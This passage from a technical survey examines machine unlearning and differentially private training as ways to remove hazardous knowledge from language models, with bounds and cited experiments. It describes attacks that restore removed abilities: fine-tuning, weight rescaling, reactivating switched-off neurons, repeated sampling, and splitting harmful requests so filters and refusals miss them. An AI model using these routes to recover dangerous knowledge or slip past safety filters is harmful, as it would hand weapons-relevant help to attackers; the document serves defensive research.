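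An optional last step makes later deletion inexact. Each owner trains a classifier to find public documents that resemble their private data, and the developer tunes all the router rows together on those documents. If an owner later withdraws, the remaining rows still reflect tuning alongside the removed expert, on documents that the removed data helped to select. This trace is very unlikely to contain a recipe. The developer can repeat the tuning without that owner, which takes about a tenth of the tokens used to train one expert, or skip the tuning and accept an average of 51.3. The developer must also delete the removed expert's own row. *MetaMoE* (2026) points out that this row starts as an average of numerical summaries of the private documents, so it reveals something about them.

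The public model is a much bigger problem for removing hazardous knowledge. On five tests of biomedical literature, it scored 48.1 on its own and 54.3 with all seven experts, so removing every expert would leave most of the biomedical ability in place. Shi and colleagues also tried to make the models reproduce documents from the mathematics data. They succeeded for 1.6% of documents with a model trained on that data, but also for 0.1% with the public model, which was not trained on it.

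Removing an expert also removes everything it learned, harmless or not. A developer who wants to delete one paper on toxins from the academic expert has to retrain that expert on up to 50 billion tokens.

### When experts share weights

Several newer designs let the separate parts share more, which makes deletion less exact. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) combines separately trained models by keeping their expert blocks apart and averaging the rest of their weights. If the developer removes an expert but keeps the old average, the deleted data still affects the shared weights. The paper says this isn't perfect unlearning and offers a moving average as an alternative.

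*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) further trains already trained models to move hazardous knowledge into experts that can then be removed. In Qwen3.5, removing those experts lowered the score on WMDP's biosecurity questions from 80.8% to 32.4%, and the score on a general knowledge test from 80.1% to 77.2%. The effect is large and fairly targeted, but it doesn't guarantee deletion, because the shared weights had already learned from the hazardous text.

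Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, made the removable parts small enough for single documents. They trained a model with a billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer has 500 neurons that are active for every article and a pool of 8,000 others. For each article, a random number generator seeded with the title picks 100 neurons from the pool. Facts that appear in only one article tend to end up in its 100 neurons, where fewer other articles interfere with them. Switching those neurons off removes the facts.

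The result closely matched a retrained reference model, including its weaknesses. Both retained facts that the retrained model could infer from other articles. In a second experiment, Ghosal and colleagues switched off the neurons for the Harry Potter books and then trained the model on part of the books' text. It relearned about as slowly as a model never trained on the books, whereas a conventionally edited model recovered within ten training steps.

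The match is still only approximate. The 500 shared neurons learn from every article, and Ghosal and colleagues measured slight leakage into them, which grew when articles shared more of the pool. If an article's neurons are only left inactive, anyone who knows the title and the generator can switch them back on once the weights are public. Setting them permanently to zero prevents that, but about 75,000 articles share each neuron in the pool, so it also removes a little of what the model learned from many other articles. The developer must define the removable units before training, so a request to remove "everything about this toxin" works only if someone has already grouped those documents.

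### Deletions chosen after seeing the model

The proof that SISA is exact assumes that nobody looks at the model before choosing what to delete. Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, object that people often ask for deletion because of something a published model revealed. This is normal with hazardous knowledge. A developer tests a model, finds that it explains how to stabilise a toxin, and deletes the documents responsible.

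SISA assigns records to shards at random, and the model's answers contain information about that assignment. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with a dataset in which every record appears twice, divided among three shards. Each shard's model memorises its own records and gives no useful answer for any others. The majority vote is right about a record only if its two copies are in different shards, which is true of about two thirds of the records. If someone asks to delete every record that the vote gets right, each remaining pair sits in a single shard, so the ensemble gets all of them wrong. Retraining from scratch with a new random assignment would get about two thirds of them right.

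They also found the problem in real neural networks. For each training image, they guessed its shard by checking which model was most confident about the correct label, then deleted the images that seemed to come from half the shards. If deletion were exact, the models for those shards would be less accurate than the others half the time. On three image datasets, the rate differed from a half by more than chance would explain.

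For hazardous knowledge the practical harm is small, because none of the remaining models has trained on a deleted document. But the developer can no longer claim that the ensemble has the same distribution as the retrained reference. Gupta and colleagues proved that differential privacy can restore the guarantee if it protects the random choices made in training, such as which records go to which model, instead of the records themselves. In their scheme, the developer adds randomness to the models' vote and retrains everything after a certain number of queries. They acknowledge that the theorem's constants are too weak to be useful in most realistic settings, although modest noise during training was enough to stop their own attack.

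FlexOlmo assigns data to experts by owner, so it has no random assignment to reveal. However, the remaining experts keep the random data order from their original training, and that order may have influenced the choice of what to delete.

People who can request deletions after seeing the model have a chance to correct mistakes. *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes a company that collects requests, processes them together and then publishes the final weights. A user, Bob, discovers only after publication that the model reproduces his personal information, and he can do nothing about it. Similarly, if a developer overlooks a hazardous document before releasing a model's weights, that document still influences every downloaded copy.

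## Differentially private training and hazardous subjects

Certified removal and SISA both change a model after someone asks for a deletion. Differentially private training limits the influence of every record from the start, so the developer has nothing to change when a request arrives. The limit also holds for copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

### Clipping, noise and accounting

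The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a batch of examples and moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the error. As Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea (2020), in *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning*, describe it, DP-SGD makes two changes. It computes each example's gradient separately and clips it, which means shortening any gradient longer than a fixed length C to exactly C. Then it adds random noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate. One step is

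w ← w − (η/B) × (Σ gᵢ·min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise)

where w is the weights, gᵢ is the gradient of example i, B is the batch size and η is the learning rate.

Clipping limits the shift that one example can cause in the sum to at most C, and the noise makes a shift of that size harder to detect. Clipping without noise gives no privacy guarantee. DP-SGD also picks each batch at random, which strengthens the guarantee because an attacker doesn't know which steps used a given example.

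Every step still reveals a little, so the developer has to keep a running total. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares this to dividing up a money budget. The simplest rule adds up the ε of all the steps, which gives a uselessly large total for a long training run. *Beyond Membership* (2025) explains that newer accounting software gives tighter totals by following the whole distribution of what an attacker could learn. According to Jagielski and colleagues, better analysis had already reduced the calculated ε by factors of more than 1,000 by 2020. Their attacks on small models came within about a factor of ten of the proven limit, which left little room for further improvements of that size.

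### A certificate without an update

Differential privacy requires that any two datasets differing in one privacy unit lead to (ε, δ)-indistinguishable models. If the two datasets are D and D∖x, the model trained on D is the one the developer already has, and the model trained on D∖x is the retrained reference. The existing model therefore satisfies the definition of certified removal for x without any update. Zhang and colleagues state this as a proposition that doesn't require a convex loss. The reference is also trained with DP-SGD, so it has the same noise and loss of ability.

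The guarantee weakens as the number of deleted records grows. Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, refined Sekhari and colleagues' estimate of the deletion capacity for convex losses. If the developer keeps only the model, with no other information about the training data, the capacity is of the order of

nεα/√(d·ln(1/δ))

where n and d are again the numbers of records and weights, and α is the extra error the developer will accept. They also proved that for some losses no such method can do better. For a million records and 10,000 weights, this lowers the estimate from 10,000 deletions to about 30 at ε = 1, δ = 10⁻⁵ and α = 0.01, ignoring constants.

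### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights that was then the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), reports a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1×10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Under this guarantee, a player in the guessing game who wrongly flags 5% of models trained without a given sequence can correctly flag at most 37% of those trained with it.

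Google trained VaultGemma on a dataset of 13 trillion tokens, in 100,000 steps of about 518,000 sequences each, with σ = 0.614. A rough calculation from these numbers shows why one sequence leaves so little trace. On average a sequence takes part in about four steps, so its clipped gradients add up to at most about 4C. The noise from all 100,000 steps adds up to about 194C in any one direction. A fact that appears in 1,000 sequences could contribute up to about 4,000C, or 20 times the noise. (This assumes that all the gradients have full length and point the same way, so a real fact would need more repetition.)

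Experiments show the same dependence on repetition. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) controlled how often facts appeared in the training data. A privately trained model learned a fact only if the fact recurred several times, and under strict privacy budgets the model didn't learn it even at the highest frequencies they tried.

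Private training therefore reduces a model's factual knowledge. On TriviaQA, a general knowledge test, VaultGemma scored 11.24, compared with 39.75 for Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of the same size. GPT-2 1.5B, from 2019, scored 6.00. On HellaSwag, which tests common sense, VaultGemma scored 39.09 and Gemma 3 scored 61.04. Gemma 3 is also a newer design, so privacy may not account for the whole gap. In *VaultGemma*, the model's announcement, Sinha and McKenna (2025) put its usefulness at about the level of ordinary models from five years earlier.

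A privately trained model may make up facts it failed to learn. Ramesh and colleagues further trained GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion weights, on Wikipedia articles, including some about AI products that appeared after its original training. When the model wrote articles about those products, 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary training, 31.6% after private training with ε = 8, and 32.9% without any further training. The privately trained version had therefore learned nothing measurable about the products, and it made up the rest of its claims. A developer who used private training to keep a model from learning rare facts about toxins would also get a model that invents rare facts about medicines.

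### From one sequence to many

The guarantee for several sequences follows from adding them one at a time. Let p be the probability of some event, such as a correct answer to a certain question, for a model trained without the sequences. Adding one sequence raises the probability to at most e^ε·p + δ. Adding another raises it to at most e^ε(e^ε·p + δ) + δ. For k sequences, the limit is at most

e^(kε)·p + k·e^((k−1)ε)·δ

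Suppose a model that never saw the sequences would answer correctly 2% of the time. With VaultGemma's numbers, training on one sequence can raise this to at most about 15%. For two sequences the formula gives a meaningless limit of 109%, and applying the same condition to wrong answers lowers it only to 98%. The δ term is negligible at first, but it passes 1 at twelve sequences, and from then on the formula gives no guarantee about any event, however unlikely. With a slightly sharper formula that Jagielski and colleagues use, this happens at thirteen.

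A single document can reach that number. Google split long documents into several sequences, included some documents up to seven times, and counted each repeated sequence as a separate privacy unit. A 5,000-token paper fills parts of at least five sequences, and seven copies fill parts of at least 35. The protection therefore depends on the length of the unit as well as on ε. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) notes that the same ε and δ give substantially different protection to sequences of 32 and 128 tokens.

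The formula works for any private method, so it ignores how DP-SGD chooses its batches. In *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians*, Ganesh (2024) calculated the guarantee for a whole group directly, using the probability of each possible number of members appearing in a batch, which gives a tighter bound. In an example with 2,000 steps, standard software reported an infinite ε for groups of nine or more records, partly because of numerical errors that the direct method avoids.

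Direct accounting would help VaultGemma mostly with the δ term. Ganesh uses k times the ε for one record as a lower limit on the ε for a group of k records. If 2.0 is the exact value for one sequence, twelve sequences have an ε of at least 24, and e^24 is about 26 billion. Ganesh's analysis assumes that the attacker sees the weights after every step, so the final weights alone may reveal less. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) replaces ε and δ with a curve of detection rates against false alarm rates, because a single pair of numbers can't describe the privacy of a group accurately. Larger groups are still easier to detect on that curve.

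### Passages that recur

Google tested VaultGemma for memorization on about a million passages drawn evenly from the training data. The testers gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no memorized passages, while every ordinary Gemma model had memorized some.

In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi (2026) ran nearly the same test on passages chosen to be easy to memorize. Each of the 14,460 passages occurs at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text, where the passage's first half has only one continuation. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of the passages exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%. Private training seems to have reduced the memorization of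 repeated text by about a third.

Both results are consistent with the theorem. Most passages in an even sample probably occur only once or a few times, and the theorem strongly limits what the model can memorize from so few sequences. Repeated passages get much weaker protection because each copy counts separately.

Five copies would be too few to explain some of the completions. One was the second half of a SHA-1 hash, an arbitrary string of letters and digits that no model could predict. Because p is practically zero for the hash, only the δ term remains, and with five copies it is less than two in a million. The hash therefore very probably occurred in more than five of Google's sequences. This is plausible because Google's dataset is many times larger than the Pile, but nobody outside Google can count the copies. Other passages may have been predictable from similar text.

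### A subject as the privacy unit

DP-SGD limits how much a model can learn from any one sequence, but the model can still learn what many sequences have in common. Sinha and McKenna explain that VaultGemma essentially doesn't learn a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can generally provide a fact that many sequences contain. A subject such as toxicology is spread over textbooks, papers, patents and forum posts, so training with DP-SGD preserves most of it.

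The theorem strongly protects a few kinds of hazardous detail. If a long genetic sequence appears in only two training sequences and nothing else helps the model predict it, the probability that the model reproduces it exactly stays below about two in a billion. The toxin temperature from the earlier example doesn't get this protection, because it appears in three documents and a model might guess it 2% of the time anyway.

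A similar objection came up early in work on privacy. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that private information often spans text written by several people, so withholding any one person's data doesn't protect it. The paper adds that information isn't necessarily less sensitive when more people share it, which is also true of instructions for making a weapon.

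A developer could try to solve this by making the privacy unit larger. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) treats all the emails from one sender, or all the summaries of one book, as a single unit. At each step, the algorithm picks some units at random and averages the gradients of several records from each. It then clips each average to length C and adds noise, so a book with 266 records has no more influence than a book with one.

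If all the toxin documents formed one unit, the theorem would cover the whole subject at ε = 2. But at VaultGemma's settings, they could together contribute only about 4C against noise of 194C, so the model would learn almost nothing from them. The developer could get almost the same result by leaving the documents out of training, without adding noise to everything else. Both approaches need labelled documents, as does sharding by subject.

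Protecting every subject this way, so that nobody has to decide in advance which ones are dangerous, would ruin the model. With 10,000 subjects, a batch could contain at most 10,000 contributions instead of 518,000, so the same noise would be about 50 times larger relative to the average gradient. The noise would also have to increase, because each subject would contribute to a much larger share of the training steps. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) warns that even units the size of one hospital's patient records make differential privacy much harder.

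### Private training as a base for deletion

*DP2Unlearning* tries to avoid the permanent loss of ability by releasing a model that isn't private. The developer trains a base model privately and saves it, then trains a copy on the same data without noise and releases that copy. When someone requests a deletion, the developer discards the released model, returns to the saved base and trains it on only the retain set. The deleted records affect the new model only through the private stage, and later training without them can't make their influence easier to detect, so the original ε still holds.

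The experiments used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. For Phi-1.5B, a small Microsoft model, a deletion took 16 minutes and 48 seconds, while retraining took 32 minutes and 42 seconds. A statistical test could not distinguish the resulting models from retrained ones, but it easily detected most of the conventional edits. DP-SGD was too computationally demanding for Llama2-7B, so for that model the researchers randomly replaced words in the training text with similar ones, which also gives a privacy guarantee.

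The guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. The ε of 1 in the main comparison applies to deleting one record, but the experiments deleted between 40 and 400. Deleting even one author means deleting 20 records, which raises ε to 20 by the group formula. The close match with the retrained models is good evidence that the deletion worked on TOFU, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also doesn't cover anything that Phi and Llama2 learned before the experiment.

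Private training also taught the base model very little. Phi's base model scored 0.42 for the overlap between its answers and the correct ones, slightly below the 0.45 it scored before any training on TOFU. It learned faster afterwards, reaching 0.996 in five passes through the data, while ordinary training needed ten to approach 1. But a language model built this way would have to learn most of its factual knowledge in the stage without noise, and the developer would have to repeat that stage for every deletion.

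## How far a guarantee about records covers a dangerous ability

The guarantees from certified removal, SISA and differentially private training all compare the released model with one trained without certain records. A developer worried about weapons wants to know whether an attacker could get dangerous help from the released model. These guarantees can rule that out only if the attacker would also fail to get such help from the model trained without those records.

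### From weights to further training

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, state the usual (ε, δ) condition as an inequality that holds for every set of possible weights. A limit on further training follows from it. Suppose an attacker downloads the weights and fine-tunes them, using a random seed to order the examples. For any one seed, fine-tuning is a fixed calculation, so some starting weights lead to success and the rest to failure. The weights that lead to success form a set, and the inequality applies to that set. Since it holds for each seed, it also holds on average over all seeds:

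Pr[success | released model] ≤ e^ε × Pr[success | reference] + δ

*Statistical Unlearning of Distributions* (Pandey and Kulkarni, 2026) uses the data-processing inequality, the general rule that processing can't make two random outcomes easier to tell apart.

With ε = 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65. If an attack succeeds against the reference with probability 0.02 and δ is 10⁻⁵, it succeeds against the released model with probability at most about 0.033, which is a strong guarantee. If the attack succeeds against the reference with probability 0.9, the formula gives a limit of 1.48, which is meaningless because no probability exceeds 1. Applying the same condition to failures lowers the limit only to 0.94, so the guarantee is of no practical use.

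The 0.02 has to be the chance that the attacker succeeds across all the runs they can make. If it is the chance that a single run succeeds, and the runs are independent, an attacker who can make 100 runs has an 87% chance of succeeding against the reference at least once.

The argument also covers changes not intended as attacks. Proud and Fram cite a study in which rounding an edited model's weights to 4 bits restored information that the edit had supposedly removed. Rounding is another calculation on the weights, so it can't help a certified model much more than it would help the reference.

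The guarantee holds only if the attacker has no other material that contains the deleted influence. For a retrieval model with a removable branch, *Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026) allows the attacker to know the architecture and the deletion procedure, and to train models of their own. But it assumes that they don't have the removed branch, the original model or any checkpoint from the original training. Someone with the branch can put it back. For the same reason, the guarantee is no use to a developer who has already published the original weights.

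The comparison also has to cover the models' weights. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, allow definitions that compare only outputs, but models with matching outputs can respond differently to further training. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a reference model on the English alone. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs matched the reference's almost perfectly in both languages. When they trained both models on Korean afterward, the bilingual one learned it much faster. A new model, trained from random weights to imitate the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the reference.

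### Documents missing from the forget set

Certified removal produces a model that matches A(D∖S), the model retrained without the forget set S. Triantafillou and colleagues call this "untraining". They would reserve "unlearning" for matching A(D∖S_full), where S_full contains every training example of the dangerous subject. In practice the two goals coincide only if S includes all of those examples.

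In their example, a model recognises shapes, and the forget set contains one star and two circles. After perfect untraining, the model no longer recognises the star, because few other stars remain in the data, but it still recognises both circles, because many other circles remain. Similarly, a model would still know a widely repeated fact about toxins after untraining on a few of the records that state it, because many others remain.

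Suppose 10,000 training documents concern a weapons subject and a classifier finds 99% of them. The developer can delete those 9,900 exactly, but the reference model, which is retrained without them, will still have trained on the other 100. Differential privacy could limit what a few missed documents add, but under group privacy that limit weakens as the number of documents grows, and for 100 it is useless. If the classifier also flags harmless documents, the certificate remains valid, but the model loses whatever it learned only from them.

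Tests designed for record deletion don't reveal the missed documents. The most common test is a membership inference attack, an attempt to tell whether a given record was in the training data. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that such an attack can fail on every record in the forget set while the model retains knowledge of the subject from other records. Tu, Hu and Ma (2024) designed a better-calibrated score in *Towards Reliable Empirical Machine Unlearning Evaluation*, based on how well an attacker can tell removed records from records the developer never used. They proved that certified removal limits how well any attacker can do this, and that full retraining always gets a perfect score, even if the retrained model can explain how to stabilise a toxin.

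An algorithm might generalise from a partial list, as training generalises from examples, but the evidence so far is discouraging. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments on corrupted training data in which algorithms built for complete lists failed catastrophically when given only some of the corrupted records. How large the partial list S must be relative to the complete list S_full is still an open question.

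It can also be unclear what belongs on the list. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. They regard such questions as policy decisions, which the training data can't settle. Some abilities have no natural list. Triantafillou and colleagues exclude these from their definition and give edge detection as an example, since a model can learn it from many different kinds of images. Troubleshooting a laboratory procedure is probably similar, because a model can learn it from ordinary biology, engineering manuals and even cooking forums.

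### Facts inferred from the retained data

Even if a list includes every document that states a fact, removing those documents may leave enough evidence to infer it. Treutlein and colleagues (2024, *Connecting the Dots*) tested this by giving five cities, including Paris, Tokyo and Lagos, code names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict the distances and directions between these cities and known ones. No training example gave the real name of a code-named city, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres away. The researchers used about 5,000 examples per city and added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to memorised figures.

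The experimenters then asked which country City 50337 is in and what people eat there. The fine-tuned models gave the correct answers for City 50337 more often than they gave those same answers for the other code names, without writing out any reasoning or seeing the distances again. In another task, models trained only on inputs and outputs of unnamed functions could sometimes write down the function. Putting up to 200 examples in the prompt worked less well than fine-tuning, so the models probably drew the inference during training.

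These results show that a model can infer some facts that do not appear explicitly in its training data, but the inferences were unreliable. The models failed to learn certain functions, and Treutlein and colleagues leave open how far the ability extends to more complex facts. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both models.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), Wang, Engels and colleagues later repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, with mixed results. With adapters in every layer, the model could predict distances or outputs but showed almost no ability to identify the city or function. A single adapter in one layer worked well for the function 3x + 2 and partly for the cities. In many cases the adapter had learned to add roughly the same vector to the model's internal activations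 whatever the text. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector points to a concept the model already has.

If they are right, fine-tuning linked the name "City 50337" to Paris, which the model already knew well. That is much easier than working out a toxin's breakdown temperature when no document gives it, so the experiments are only weak evidence that a model could reconstruct a deleted recipe. They are also weak evidence that it couldn't, because current models are far more capable than GPT-4 and can reason at length when they answer.

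A model that infers a deleted fact from retained data doesn't violate a certificate, because the reference model can make the same inference. A developer could delete the evidence as well as the fact. But Treutlein and colleagues mention descriptions of standard laboratory protocols as possible evidence about pathogens, and deleting those would make the model less useful to biologists. The developer would also have to predict which harmless documents imply something dangerous in combination.

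### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

An attacker can also put the missing knowledge into the prompt. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a developer who perfectly removes the concept of a tiger from a model. The model still knows what cats, stripes and large animals are, and it needs some of that knowledge to recognise a zebra. A user who writes that a tiger is a big striped cat gives the model enough to reason about tigers again.

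Shumailov and colleagues argue from examples and report no experiment, but their conclusion about exact deletion is sound. A model that never learned about tigers can still follow a definition of them given in a prompt. The guarantee covers prompts just as it covers fine-tuning, so a prompt that works on the reference model almost certainly works on a certified model with a small ε.

Removal still helps if the removed knowledge is hard to find, because the attacker must find it without the model. Giving the model a search tool weakens this defence, since the model can then look up the knowledge itself.

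Shumailov and colleagues recommend filtering prompts and answers while people use the model, but acknowledge that filters also have limits. A user can split a dangerous task into questions that each look harmless, or learn from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested whether models themselves refuse a harmful request when they have to infer it from separate pieces of text, as a filter reading the same text would also have to do. Models responded safely 100% of the time when the request appeared word for word, but only 52% to 60% of the time when they had to infer it, depending on how the pieces fitted together. The rate averaged 42% when the experimenters scattered the pieces through a very long text.

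### Matching a reference that lacks the ability

Of the possible guarantees about a dangerous ability, the one closest to existing theorems would combine a certificate with a test. The developer would prove that the released model is (ε, δ)-indistinguishable from A(D∖S_full), the reference model trained without the records in S_full, and show by testing that attacks on the reference rarely succeed. The certificate covers every attack, but the developer has to assume that S_full contains every record that contributes to the ability and that its tests included the best attack on the reference within the attacker's budget.

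Testing the reference model leaves little reason to have a certificate, because the developer must first train that model and can then release it instead of the updated one. Yoon and colleagues suggest a smaller retrained model as one substitute when full retraining is too expensive. This substitute is risky for hazardous knowledge because a larger model may infer facts that a smaller one can't.

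The probability of 0.02 in the earlier example is also an average over training runs, and one reference is only one run. If an attack fails against a single reference, the usual 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate across references is 95%. To lower that limit to 2% by testing alone, the developer would have to train 149 references independently and see the attack fail on all of them. Far fewer may be enough, since runs of the same recipe usually behave alike, but the developer would have to assume how much they vary.

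When the list of records is complete, exact retraining provably satisfies the certificate half for any model, and certified methods do so for linear models and small networks. For a partial list, Triantafillou and colleagues present their definition as a sketch. They don't specify how to measure closeness or give an algorithm that meets the definition.

### Removing a distribution instead of a list

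Another approach treats the unwanted subject as a probability distribution over possible documents. Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo (2025), in *Distributional Unlearning*, call the unwanted distribution p₁ and the one worth keeping p₂. They look for edited training data with a distribution p that satisfies

KL(p₁‖p) ≥ α and KL(p₂‖p) ≤ β

(They write ε for β.) The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much worse the second distribution predicts data from the first than the first distribution itself does. A large α therefore means the edited data are a poor guide to the unwanted subject, and a small β means they are still a good guide to everything else.

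Allouah and colleagues proved that this bounds the average error of a model that predicts labels and has the lowest possible error on the edited data. On the unwanted subject, the model's average error exceeds the best achievable by at least α minus a correction for differences in the inputs. On the wanted subjects, its average error exceeds the best by at most β. The theorem applies to a subject and doesn't depend on how the model works inside. But it bounds only average error, so a model could do badly on most questions about toxins and still answer a dangerous one correctly. The theorem also assumes that the developer retrains on the edited data, and it doesn't cover an attacker who trains the model further.

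For bell-shaped distributions with the same spread, Allouah and colleagues calculated the best possible trade-off exactly. If K = KL(p₁‖p₂), then for any α of at least K the smallest achievable β is

β = (√α − √K)²

Training on the wanted data alone gives α = K and β = 0, so removal up to K does not reduce performance on the wanted subject. When the dangerous subject closely resembles a useful one, K is small. If K is 0.1, deleting every unwanted document gives only α = 0.1, because a model trained on the wanted documents already predicts the unwanted ones well. Raising α to 0.4 then raises β to 0.1 on the wanted subject. Real text doesn't follow these distributions, but the formula illustrates why virology for vaccines and virology for weapons are so hard to separate.

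The experiments aimed only to halve a model's score on the unwanted category, and measured what share of the unwanted examples had to be deleted to do so. Choosing which examples to delete reduced that share from 90% to 75% for spam messages, and from 80% to 50% for photographs of cats. A developer who has found the hazardous documents has little reason to keep any of them, so needing fewer deletions would be a minor benefit.

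Pandey and Kulkarni replace the single KL number with a detection curve like the one in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*. Their version implies the KL version and extends to combinations of text and images. Their theorem about later predictions guarantees that at least one way of scoring outcomes gives clearly different averages on the edited data and the unwanted data, but that score may be unrelated to anyone's ability to build a weapon.

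### A minimum cost of restoring the ability

A developer of an open model may care more about how much work an attacker must do than about how closely the model resembles a reference. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) define a guarantee about the attacker's work in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. For a given attack, they count the training updates needed to bring the expected error on the dangerous task down to a chosen threshold. A certificate is a lower bound on this count, calculated from some property of the released model.

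The certificate must hold for every attack in a stated family, so the developer must specify which weights the attacker may change, which training algorithm and learning rates they may use, and whether they may transform the model first. An attack outside the family can be faster. To turn a minimum number of updates into a minimum price, the certificate would also have to include the cost of any preparation.

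Rosati and colleagues proved that removing information from a model isn't enough to guarantee a minimum time for recovering a dangerous ability. An attacker can rescale the model's weights so that it computes the same outputs but learns faster during fine-tuning. Rescaling doesn't change how much information the model contains, so a guaranteed minimum recovery time based only on that amount can't exceed the recovery time of the fastest rescaled version. They also constructed a model that contains no information about the dangerous task but recovers the ability in a single update. Earlier work proved limits on recovery speed, but only for specified attacks.

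If an attacker needs some minimum effort to restore the ability in the reference model, a certificate about records would extend a similar minimum to the released model. For example, if an attacker can restore the ability within 10,000 updates in only 2% of reference models, the chance of doing so in the released model is at most 3.3% at ε = 0.5. But somebody would still have to establish the minimum for the reference model.

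Researchers measure how much fine-tuning restores removed knowledge only for the attacks they try. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training data and also suppressed medical knowledge during training. To match an unfiltered model on medical papers, their billion-weight model needed more than 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as a model with filtering alone. Another attacker might need far fewer tokens. *TamperBench* (2026) cites a finding that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while the best defences withstand only several hundred when other people attack them.

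### A limit on success at stated tasks

The most modest guarantee puts an upper limit on how often one fixed model gives dangerous help on a stated set of tasks. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) proves a version for a single prompt. A tester samples n answers, counts how many leak the forbidden information, and calculates an upper confidence limit on the probability that the next answer leaks it. The theorem assumes independent samples and a judge that recognises every leak, but nothing about how the model works.

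If none of 1,000 answers leaks anything, the tester can be 99% confident that the probability of a leak is below 0.46% per answer. But an attacker can also ask 1,000 times, and at a leak rate of 0.46% would expect four or five leaks. To be equally confident that the attacker's overall chance of getting a leak is below 1%, the tester would need about 460,000 answers without one.

Many tests check only the answer a model gives when it always picks the most likely next word, so they can miss information that random sampling would reveal. Scholten and colleagues found that ordinary random sampling recovered most or all of the supposedly removed information from models treated with the best unlearning methods of the time. *Leak@k* (2025) illustrates how this can happen. Once the model picks the first sensitive token by chance, it assigns much higher probabilities to the ones that follow.

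This guarantee doesn't need a forget set or a reference, so it applies directly to a dangerous ability, but it covers only the prompt the tester sampled from. The tester can extend it to a list of prompts by taking more samples, but an attacker can write a prompt that isn't on the list. The same statistics work for a fixed fine-tuning attack if the tester repeats the whole attack many times with new seeds and counts the successes. Changing the learning rate makes it a different attack, so the tester would have to start again.

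## Proved limits on editing a finished model

Because full retraining takes so much compute, most practical methods edit the finished model, and the edits that need the least compute use only the documents to be removed, called the forget set. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) proved a limit on what such edits can achieve when a model has been trained in stages. They call an editing method local if it uses only gradients computed on the forget set.

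The simplest local method is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to increase the model's error on each unwanted document. Two refinements, NPO and SimNPO, make these updates smaller as the unwanted text becomes less likely.

### Two training orders and one edit

Language models usually learn in stages, for example general text first, then instructions, then refusals. Yu and colleagues model this with linear regression that has more weights than it needs, so that many different settings of the weights make nearly the same predictions. Each stage fits a dataset with inputs X and labels y by minimising

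‖Xθ − y‖² + μ‖θ − θ_prev‖²

where θ is the weights, θ_prev is the weights from the previous stage, and μ sets how strongly the new weights stay near the old ones. Because of the second term, training on dataset A and then B gives different weights from training on B and then A.

Now suppose a developer applies the same gradient ascent to both models. If Δ₀ is the difference between their weights before the edit, the difference after t steps is

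Δₜ = (I + (2η/k)·UᵀU)ᵗ Δ₀

Here I is the identity matrix, η is the step size, and U holds the inputs of the k records in the forget set. The labels cancel because they are the same for both models. The matrix in brackets stretches the difference in every direction the forget set covers and leaves the others unchanged, so the difference never shrinks. If each step stretches it by 10% in some direction, a difference of 0.01 in that direction grows to about 1.2 after 50 steps and 138 after 100.

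Yu and colleagues prove that the gap between the two models' predictions also grows exponentially after some number of steps. The proof assumes the data come from continuous distributions and there are at least as many test points as records in the forget set. If both models closely matched the reference, their predictions would be close to each other, so when the gap is large, at least one of them fails to match it.

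Much of this growth comes from gradient ascent itself, which pushes the predictions on the forget set away from the correct labels without limit. Even a single model with a known history would therefore eventually overshoot its reference. The more useful result is that the difference in weights never shrinks, so even stopping early can't bring both models exactly to the reference.

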